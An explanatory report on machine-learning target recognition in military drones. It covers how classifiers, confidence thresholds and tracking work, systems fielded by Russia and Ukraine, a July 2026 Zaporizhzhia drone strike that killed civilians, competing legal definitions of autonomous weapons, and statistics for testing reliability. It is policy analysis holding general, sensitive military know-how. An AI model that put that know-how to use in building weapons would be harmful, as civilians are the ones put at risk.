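# Governing machine-learning target recognition on autonomous military aircraft

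## How an uncrewed aircraft recognises a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". On an uncrewed aircraft, it can mark possible targets for a remote operator or help steer the aircraft onto one of them. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons from November 2026, traces image-based weapon guidance back to the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which in the 1980s compared the ground below with stored images of terrain. Software now learns its classes from example images, and a computer able to run it costs a few hundred dollars.

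Armies want target-recognition software on board because jamming cuts the radio link between aircraft and operator, and because people who watch video for hours grow tired and miss things. But once software picks out what an aircraft will hit, how reliable it must be and who is responsible for its mistakes become questions of law and public policy.

### From the sensor to the attack

A daylight camera records colour and shape, while an infrared camera records heat. In infrared, a tank with a warm engine stands out at night, but a painted marking at the same temperature as the metal around it may not show up. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses the movement of the aircraft carrying it to form detailed images of the ground, and it works through cloud and in darkness. It shows no colour, and to most people a vehicle in its images looks like a cluster of bright dots. The cheap attack drones used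 in the war in Ukraine mostly carry cameras.

The software first runs detection, in which it scans a video frame for anything that might be an object of interest, such as a vehicle on a road, and draws a box around it. The target classifier, the trained model inside the ATR system, then classifies the object by computing a raw number for each class it covers, for example 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "car". In one common design, the software raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each of these powers and divides each result by the sum of all three. That gives 0.87 for "tank", 0.12 for "truck" and a little under 0.02 for "car".

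The system then outputs "tank" with a confidence score of 0.87. This score may not equal the probability that the answer is right. In this design, the system divides a total of 1 among the classes the developers chose, so it still scores a vehicle of any other kind as if it belonged to one of them.

The software shows the box on the operator's screen only if its confidence score reaches a set threshold. A box that scores between 0.8 and 0.9 appears if the threshold is 0.8 but stays hidden if it is 0.9. A lower threshold catches more of the real tanks but also marks more tractors as tanks. The software then tracks the vehicle by matching the box from one frame to the next and predicting where the vehicle will be if a tree briefly hides it.

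The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about such systems. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the same sequence of detection, classification and tracking. Not every weapon uses all three steps. A tracker can follow a patch of pixels that a person has selected, without the software classifying what they show.

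A person may step in at several points. Before launch, someone chooses the area, the classes to look for and the threshold. In flight, an operator can look at the marked object and accept or reject it. With VGI-9, for example, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, the pilot flies to the area, studies an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen, confirms the target by eye and switches on the lock. The drone then flies itself, though the pilot can still make small corrections to its course if the radio link survives.

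The farther away the software can recognise a target, the longer the person has to look at it. CSIS reported that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 km/h, a speed chosen here for illustration, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. The CSIS figures date from before June 2025, and practitioners disagreed about them even then. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and found that their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

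Differences in cameras and weather probably explain part of the gap. Different uses of the word "recognise" may explain more of it, because CSIS also gives two kilometres as the distance for locking on. Locking on requires holding a dark blob in the middle of the picture, which takes far fewer pixels than telling a troop carrier from an ambulance. A range figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task it refers to.

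### Learning from labelled examples

Developers train a modern classifier on labelled examples instead of writing down what a tank looks like. They collect images, pay people to draw boxes around the objects and name them, and run the model on the labelled images. Wherever the model's answer differs from the label, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to bring its answer closer to the label. After many thousands of these corrections, the developers test the model on images they held back from training.

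The model learns whatever features happen to separate the labels in its training images. If every tank in those images stood on summer grass, the model may have learned to recognise tanks partly by the grass, and it may fail in snow. Engineers call this difference between the training data and the data in use "dataset shift".

Images of ordinary cars are plentiful online, but there are few of a particular air-defence vehicle half under a net, taken from above at dusk through a drone's cheap lens. The army that owns the vehicle hides it, other armies keep their own imagery secret, and labelling requires people who can tell variants apart. The targets also change. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys, and CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers often retrain their models for this reason.

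Ukrainian firms have adapted to the shortage by training small models on small datasets, which they gather from their own missions or from social media. Ukraine's defence ministry also selects relevant footage and lets companies train on it inside a protected environment. Russia's defence ministry has built a service that gives developers access to data on the combat use of drones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a Russian product called Mushtra-E, which lets air force headquarters, permanent airbases and units in the field retrain recognition models themselves, using only imagery from their own aircraft. Developers can also fill gaps with synthetic data, which comes from a simulation or another computer model rather than a sensor in the field.

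Some of the software was first developed for civilian use. The American firm Skydio told CSIS that its recognition software started out in consumer drones that followed athletes.

### Three kinds of aircraft

Small attack drones are the most common type. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the nose camera. The final approach is the hardest part to fly because the video can lag by two or three seconds and jammers protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. Operators told CSIS that the success rate for most FPV missions is only 10 to 15 percent. Based on interviews with people who make and use the equipment, CSIS estimates that the rate rises to around 70 to 80 percent when software flies the final approach.

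With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot only has to find a target, such as a truck, in the zoomed picture and flip one switch. A red square then closes around the target, and the software homes in on it. Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft that initially cost about $300, has a simpler form of homing. It follows contrast and movement but, according to CSIS, does not classify what it follows, so strictly speaking it has a tracker and no target recognition.

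A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area and then destroys itself when it hits its target. Because it can search, it has more use for a classifier, but the best-known Russian type, the Lancet, has mostly worked under human direction. A separate reconnaissance drone finds the target, people at a ground station select it, and the station sends coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. One Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira" that he can switch on for the final approach. When the manufacturer credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. The lock has also failed. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last moment and struck a pile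 of debris.

The newest kind of uncrewed aircraft is a jet that flies with crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. An aircraft of this size can carry radar as well as cameras, and the pilot of a crewed jet nearby can give it tasks. It is also too expensive to lose on a doubtful target. Its first intended role is air combat, where it must recognise other aircraft against the sky. This is in some ways easier than recognising objects in a village street, though the distances are much longer.

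### What is in service in late 2026

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote after June 5, 2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy." They use the term for an aircraft that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. They describe narrower aids, including target recognition and help with navigation, as routine in Ukraine.

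The routine is recent. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it contracted that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using such drones at scale. A fair part of Ukraine's target recognition happens on the ground, where software called Avengers searches the video that drones send to the army's Delta network. ZIR's product, one of the more ambitious on-board systems, detects and locks onto targets by itself from a kilometre away and can fly on without a link for up to three kilometres, according to CSIS. Ukraine has gone further in trials. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

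Russia has built lock-on into its cheapest weapons. According to CSIS, every mass-produced Molniya now has basic homing, and Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists the same civilian computing module, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, in Molniyas, in a Shahed long-range drone and in a new cruise missile. The module alone shows that a weapon can run recognition software, but not what the software does. In August 2026, Russia's deputy defence minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said his forces were paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets on their own, according to Sputnik's report from a training ground, *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). His statement also calls for caution, because Sputnik is a state agency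 and gave no results.

In the United States, much of the work on recognition takes place away from the aircraft. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project to find objects in drone video, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026. Skydio's X10D reconnaissance drone, by contrast, detects and tracks objects on board, using daylight and infrared video. The company has sent about a thousand drones to Ukraine. CSIS reports a request of roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that started with $225 million, but this money is for buying and integrating drones and is not a guide to how well they recognise targets. The American services generally do not publish recognition ranges, so there are few American figures to compare with the Ukrainian ones.

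### The V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

CSIS judges the Russian V2U, a small loitering munition with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, to be the aircraft closest to full autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who took apart copies from June and July 2025 found mobile-phone modems in them, but copies from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes that the later aircraft search for, identify and select targets without an operator. They reportedly run YOLOv5, a widely available detection program. They fly in groups of six or seven, and CSIS infers that painted marks on their wings may let each aircraft's camera pick out the others.

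The lack of a modem in later V2Us is good evidence that nobody confirms their targets, since a person would need a link to do so. Earlier V2Us did have modems. In the most striking incident CSIS describes, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. The aircraft that specialists examined in the following weeks still had modems, so a person could have sent the group there. The evidence for autonomy in that incident is how the drones behaved. Militarnyi, writing in November 2026, still describes the V2U as having a two-way link, which fits the early version.

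It is also unclear what kinds of object the V2U's software can tell apart. CSIS says it relies on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", yet YOLO-family programs normally assign a class to each box they draw.

In a newer case, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three people. The New York Times investigated, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise its findings. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Ukrainian officials and experts believe its software chose the final target on the approach, probably propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them. Bondar called this the first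 documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CSIS's earlier study of Russia had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but that may mean injuries rather than deaths.

The evidence comes from one side in the war, and it is uneven. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to control them, and the group of about six gave off no radio signals. Reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. This makes it likely that no person was steering at the end. The claim that the software chose among objects by class, instead of flying to a preset point, depends on what Ukrainian experts say they read in the unencrypted module.

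Accounts also differ on how common such drones are. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described mass deployment. Meduza and Militarnyi describe tests that began in May, and according to Meduza, only lock-on to a target chosen by a human had been used at scale. Waves of experimental drones over one city would fit both descriptions.

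None of this overturns the CSIS judgment. People picked the petrol station and programmed the route. If the Ukrainian account is right, the software made only the final choice among the objects there, but that was enough to bring a warhead down among civilians. That final choice may also be the one that counts under the legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

### What an object's class leaves open

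The law of war does not classify objects by type, such as tank or truck. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, and the United States is not, though it accepts the three basic rules in substance.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify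 the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

A classifier's output provides a small part of the information needed to recognise a target. A classifier may correctly label an object at a petrol station "propane tank", but that label doesn't show whether the station fuels an army or the neighbourhood's cars, or who is standing at the pumps.

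The difficulty is clearer with military ambulances, which armies often build on the same chassis as troop carriers, so the two can share an outline. The law protects an ambulance because of its medical work, and the red cross on its side only makes that protection visible. An infrared camera may not show the cross, and radar will not. The classifier may also have no suitable class. CSIS's list of classes for the ZIR system includes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, but not ambulances. A system with only those classes would have to label an ambulance as a minivan, a truck or an armoured vehicle, perhaps with a high score.

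Developers could add an ambulance class, and an alert that an object may be an ambulance would help a careful operator. But the class would not show whether a vehicle is a lawful target, because the vehicle looks the same on camera whether or not it is carrying ammunition. An ambulance that carries ammunition can lose its protection, though normally only after its users ignore a warning, and a civilian van that carries ammunition can be a lawful target.

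A classifier's label can stay correct while the lawfulness of an attack changes. When a tank advances on a position, it is a military objective and the enemy may attack it. If the tank stops and the crew climb out with their hands up, the Protocol forbids making them the object of attack, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ban covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as having surrendered. Once the crew have walked away, the enemy may again destroy the empty tank. A classifier could return "tank" at 0.99 in every frame of this scene.

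Software could in principle learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but examples of surrender seen from a drone must be even rarer than examples of tanks. If a drone flying at 100 km/h locked on to a tank from a kilometre away and then lost its link, it would have about half a minute left to fly, and nobody could call it off if the crew opened the hatches to surrender.

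## When target recognition makes an aircraft an autonomous weapon

Under US policy, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who picks the target. A drone that loses its radio link half a minute before it reaches a tank and finishes the attack alone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose that tank. The distinction matters because autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before full development and again before use.

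The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Most other definitions also use "select" and "engage," but governments disagree about what "select" covers.

### What "select" and "engage" mean

Engaging a target means using force against it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, reviewed a decade of UN debate on the subject and found that no government had proposed a different meaning (*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

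"Select" is harder to interpret. The directive's glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement." On this definition, software that draws a box around a truck and labels it "truck" has not yet selected a target. Selection happens when that particular truck is identified as the one to engage. A commander who orders an attack on "any truck in the valley" has chosen a class of target, but someone or something else must still select which truck to attack.

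Military staffs often use "selection" more broadly. Sari describes how NATO planners list possible targets, check that each is lawful, rank them, and have the crew confirm the target just before the attack. No weapon now in use selects targets by itself in this sense, because people still decide which kinds of object to attack and where. If selection means only the last step, weapons have selected targets by themselves for decades.

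Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, shows the difference. Britain told the UN talks in 2018 that such a system detects targets using parameters set by people but doesn't select them by its own reasoning. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) treats Phalanx in its automatic mode as an existing autonomous weapon. The glossary of the Pentagon directive, which his office there rewrote, supports him because it defines selection in terms of the individual target.

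### The American categories

Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means a person can watch them and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They are still autonomous because they will fire if the operator does nothing.

The U.S. Department of Defense glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the final approach, but the operator must still decide which targets to attack.

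A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Their users must follow procedures that maximize the chance that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator selected.

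The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft such as reconnaissance drones, however well their software recognises tanks. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, which arguably include a small attack drone that a pilot flies by video all the way into its target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A cheap foam drone running a free detection program can therefore count as an autonomous weapon even when an expensive jet does not.

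### The Red Cross and UN definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 it took "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

The UN discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. If a weapon must do all three things by itself, a government could argue that its weapon doesn't identify targets because engineers described them in advance. To close this loophole, the group added that a system still meets the definition when people have set the potential targets or their characteristics.

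Some governments then objected that the addition would cover ordinary homing missiles. By June 2026 the draft's description excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system" (quoted in Sari). The ICRC (2026) called the resulting description workable and urged governments not to narrow it.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. Hours earlier, he had explained for the record how governments should read the description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose. A specific group of targets means one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined,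 such as a formation they have identified, and not a class within which the system picks the objects.

The UN description and the American directive treat groups of targets in nearly the same way. They differ on capability, because the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend it to do.

### Four cases

Applied to four aircraft, the definitions give these results:

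| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross definition | UN description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finishes its attack on a vehicle a person chose after the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The same drone must find the vehicle again among similar ones | Autonomous if it matches only the class, though the text is unclear | Probably autonomous | Autonomous if it matches only the class |
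| A loitering munition searches a box for any air-defence radar | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| A jet classifies contacts and asks its controller for permission | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous if it cannot fire without permission; otherwise open to dispute |

When a drone finishes an attack on a vehicle that a person chose, its software steers the drone but does not select the target, even if the drone misses. If an American drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then veered into a pile of debris, as a Russian Lancet once did, the directive would treat the result as an unintended engagement and still class the drone as semi-autonomous.

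Whether a drone is an autonomous weapon depends largely on what it does when it loses its target lock. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that some makers add autonomy as a fallback for a lost communications link, so the weapon isn't autonomous on most flights but can become so. A drone that loses the truck its operator chose selects a target itself if it then looks for another truck, but not if it crashes or turns back.

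Finding the same vehicle again is the hardest of the four cases. Suppose the chosen truck drives under some trees and four trucks of the same model come out. Software that has stored a picture of the chosen truck might recognise it by its load or a broken window. A classifier that has learned only the class "truck" cannot tell the four apart. It might select the one with the highest score, which could be any of the three trucks that nobody chose.

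Under the better reading of the directive, the software has selected the target. The directive's rule for missiles that lock on after launch depends on keeping other targets out of the seeker's reach, and here three other trucks are within it. A defender of the drone could argue that the operator selected one truck and that the drone "is intended" to hit only that one. If the operator had chosen the whole convoy, the same software on the same flight would be semi-autonomous, because any of the four trucks would be a chosen target. The UN description leads to the same result. The Red Cross's broad meaning of "select" includes the new search itself, so the drone might count as autonomous even if it recognised the right truck. None of the definitions specifies how reliably the software must distinguish the chosen vehicle from its neighbours.

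Noah Tan describes a larger version of this problem in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 30 km/h, a speed chosen here for illustration, a tank could by then be ten kilometres away in any direction, which gives a search area of more than 300 square kilometres. The commander selected a specific group, but a drone searching that area could not tell whether a tank it found had belonged to the formation. Tan argues that the search would break the chain of human judgement, and the directive doesn't settle the matter.

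Israel's Harpy, a radar-hunting munition in use since the 1990s, clearly meets all three definitions of an autonomous weapon. It flies to an area its users have chosen, detects radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without human approval. Its users decide the area and the class of target, but the munition selects the specific radar to attack. Harpy recognises radio signals, so a weapon can meet all three definitions without image recognition.

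Whether a weapon selects its own targets can depend on the area it is allowed to search, even when the software is the same. If a crew fires a homing missile at a single radar that reliable intelligence has placed on a certain hill, the crew has selected the target. If the crew lets the missile search a whole valley for any radar of that type, Sari notes, the missile comes closer to selecting its own targets.

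A jet that classifies contacts but requires permission to fire is semi-autonomous under the directive, which allows software to bring possible targets to an operator's attention. Horowitz describes the US Air Force's planned collaborative aircraft as semi-autonomous, with a human pilot flying nearby and overseeing the use of force. He then imagines a later version that a commander sends out with authority to attack enemy bombers. That version is autonomous because it launches its missiles once it has identified a bomber, though Horowitz stresses that the commander remains responsible.

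It also matters whether the request asks the controller to approve the shot or only gives them a chance to veto it. If the jet reports a contact and jamming blocks the reply for ten seconds, a jet that requires a "yes" holds its fire, while one that fires unless it receives a "no" shoots. The second arrangement is operator-supervised and therefore autonomous, though the controller's screen might look much the same in both cases.

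### Semi-autonomous by doctrine only

The jet in the table might be able to fire without permission. Its maker may have built in a lock that prevents this, or its air force may have ordered crews not to let it fire without their permission. In the second case, only the order makes the jet semi-autonomous, because nothing in the aircraft stops it from firing on its own.

The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, for example, could be autonomous weapons but are reportedly used as semi-autonomous ones. Tan writes in Just Security that an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort.

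The directive makes this possible because its two main definitions overlap. An Altius "can" select and engage targets, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. If its users intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected, it also fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The glossary has no rule for choosing between the two, but the rules on senior review in effect provide one. They exempt a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. Under the same rules, commanders need new approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption.

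There is good reason to consider intention when defining autonomous weapons, because a definition based only on capability would include a large share of existing missiles, many of which crews have always fired at targets they had chosen. A crew can fire almost any homing missile into an area where nobody has picked a target, and the missile will home in on whatever its seeker finds.

But outsiders can't inspect an intention. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without needing a data link to their operators. The manufacturer disputes that the weapon acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its strikes. An investigator with a wrecked drone can show that it had no modem, as Ukrainian specialists did with the later V2Us, but can't tell from the wreck what orders the crew had. An army can also withdraw an order within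 hours, without changing the aircraft.

The reading that the UN group's chair put on record avoids part of this difficulty, because under it an Altius that can act alone has the relevant capability whatever its users intend. But the exception for targets that people have chosen still depends on use, specifically on what those people did before a particular attack. The chair said that governments should read the provisions together, which leaves them room to argue about a weapon that can either act alone or attack targets people have chosen.

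### Whether the definition should cover software that assigns targets

In all of these cases, the recognition software runs on the aircraft, but it could equally run on a server at headquarters. Writing for CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that the American definition should cover server-based software, and that the directive's revision, which the White House ordered in June 2026, should make this explicit.

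They start from the directive's own test, which depends on the human role in choosing targets, not on what the weapon is made of. Command software can already combine video and other sensor data, and they expect it soon to choose what to strike, and when, without an operator. In their view, it would then be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, while officials still look for autonomy in the aircraft or munition. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or as the software that commands one. Otherwise, they argue, the rules on testing and accountability would not cover the software that makes the decision to kill.

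Suppose a program on a server finds a truck in one drone's video and sends its position to a second drone, which flies there and explodes. The second drone didn't select the target, but it isn't semi-autonomous either, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person selected the truck. The server and the drone together select and engage a target with no person in between, so on a sensible reading they already form one autonomous weapon system.

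The UN description makes this reading easier because it covers weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components". Sari takes this to mean that target selection can happen in the weapon, in another component or in both. The directive has no such phrase, and it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Bondar and Mande are right that this leaves a gap, since a military service that bought the server's software separately, as a command tool, might conclude that the directive didn't apply to the software.

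But they also say that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction." That would include programs that plan fuel deliveries or translate intercepted phone calls, since both can lead to a kill. Their proposed definition would exclude these programs because neither can engage a target. The objection that a wide definition would cover ordinary planning tools is therefore right about the added sentence, but not about the definition.

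There are also practical reasons to treat planning tools separately. Sari writes that at least one human decision separates decision-support software, such as the Pentagon's Maven, from any use of force. Wood and colleagues argue that decision-support software and autonomous weapons mostly go wrong in different ways. People using software that recommends targets may be tempted to hand over a judgement they ought to make themselves. For an autonomous weapon with a narrow task, the main worry is whether it works reliably. Testing a recommendation tool only for accuracy would therefore show little about whether its users still think before they approve a target.

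If an officer approves a long list of suggested targets at a glance, the software still falls outside all three definitions, even though he may have contributed almost no judgment of his own. This is a serious weakness, but classifying the software as an autonomous weapon would not make him review the list more carefully.

Tan makes a more modest proposal in Just Security. He thinks the existing categories are sound, but wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a specific target group must be and which category covers newer planning software, such as agents that draw up courses of action for a commander. A clear rule on groups would help with the scattered tanks and, if it also covered single vehicles, with the four trucks. Both cases are closer to what armies do today than a fully automatic headquarters is.

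Tan's update would not by itself settle the case of the server and the drone. He accepts that weapons may become parts of a larger network and that this would make a definition based on a single weapon system harder to apply. The directive could address this by adding a sentence stating that a weapon system includes any software that gives it targets without a person selecting them in between. That would cover the server but not Maven or the fuel planner.

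Anduril's Lattice software shows how such a rule would work. Sari lists it as a decision-support tool that detects and classifies objects for people to look at. Tan describes it as the platform Altius drones use to coordinate their hunting. Both descriptions can be correct, because the category depends on what the software is connected to and whether a person must approve each target. An army would therefore have to classify the software when it bought it and again whenever it connected a new weapon or removed an approval step.

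## What reliability means for a target classifier

The legal definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on who selects the target and do not set a minimum accuracy for the software. A drone that recognises tanks well can therefore fall into the same category as one that recognises them badly, so a separate standard is needed to decide whether either is fit for use.

The reliability of a target classifier is how well it performs a stated task under stated operating conditions: the sensor, viewing angle, weather, terrain, target variants and enemy countermeasures. "95 percent reliable" is too vague to test. A tester could check whether a system finds 95 percent of T-72 tanks standing in the open, in summer daylight, from 500 to 1,000 metres away. The result would not show how well the system performs in snow.

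In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that a weapon can be called reliable only for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. His example is a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory but may jam more often in a tropical forest and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech will have less trouble with it than a beginner.

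### Accuracy, robustness and predictability

Accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that are right on one set of test images. Robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when conditions change. A survey of radar recognition, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), lists the two as separate aims, and work on one can harm the other. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested models on images of 18 classes of military vehicle with parts of each image covered. Scattered cover such as rain or snow reduced performance more than a solid obstruction did. Further training on military vehicles raised accuracy on clear images but made the models less robust, especially when the researchers retrained only the final part of the model, which assigns the class. An army therefore can't tell from scores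 on clear images which of two versions will be more accurate in snow.

Radar researchers build this distinction into their tests. MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of vehicles, has standard operating conditions and several "extended" ones. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes one extended test in which the model learns from images taken looking down at 17 degrees, then has to classify vehicles seen at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Other extended tests change the version of the vehicle or add noise.

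A weapon is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, including its mistakes. Wood's example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source ahead of it and generally can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. Its users know how it will behave, so it is predictable, but it isn't reliable at sparing civilian transmitters. Wood blames the users if they fire it into an area that contains both kinds of transmitter.

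The behaviour of trained classifiers is harder to predict. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make or why, and so may be unable to set limits that would prevent them. They think users with good practical judgement can reduce the danger. But users need evidence on which to base that judgement, and for a classifier the evidence is mainly a record of where it has failed before.

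### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose a system examines vehicles one by one and raises an alarm for each one it classifies as a target. An alarm for a real target is a true positive (TP), and an alarm for anything else is a false positive (FP). A target that raises no alarm is a false negative (FN), and any other vehicle that raises none is a true negative (TN). Three measures follow:

- Sensitivity, the share of targets that the system finds = TP / (TP + FN)
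- Specificity, the share of other vehicles that it correctly passes over = TN / (TN + FP)
- Precision, the share of alarms that are right = TP / (TP + FP)

Take 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets, and a system with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. On average it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 9.9 | 980.1 | 990 |

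Of the 19.4 alarms, 9.5 are correct, a precision of 49 percent. A weapon that attacked on every alarm would strike slightly more wrong vehicles than right ones. Precision is this low because the system encounters 99 other vehicles for every target, so even a 1 percent error rate among them produces about as many false alarms as there are correct ones.

Accuracy does not measure this problem. The system classifies 98.96 percent of the vehicles correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99 percent without finding any targets.

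Precision also depends on the proportion of vehicles that are targets. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, the same system would raise 475 true alarms and 5 false ones, so its precision would be 99 percent. A developer who tests on equal numbers of tanks and civilian cars can honestly report 99 percent precision, and the buyer may then fly the system over a road where precision falls to 49 percent. To reach 99 percent on that road without losing sensitivity, the system could raise a false alarm for only about one in 10,000 non-target vehicles.

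Whether to raise the alarm threshold, which lowers sensitivity but improves specificity, depends on the harm each kind of mistake could do. A tank that the classifier misses may kill the soldiers the drone was meant to protect, and a false alarm may lead the drone to kill a family in a van.

### How many trials a claim needs

A system that has made no mistakes in 100 trials may still make one in every 50. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher error rate, an error-free record would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

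Showing that a system misses fewer than one tank in 20 takes about 60 faultless trials. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and a single error during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700. Showing the false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 needed on the busy road would take 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. These numbers apply to one set of operating conditions, so an army that wants the same assurance for snow needs another 3,000 or 30,000 trials there. Synthetic images can supply enough trials, but they count as evidence only to the extent that they resemble the images the sensor will record.

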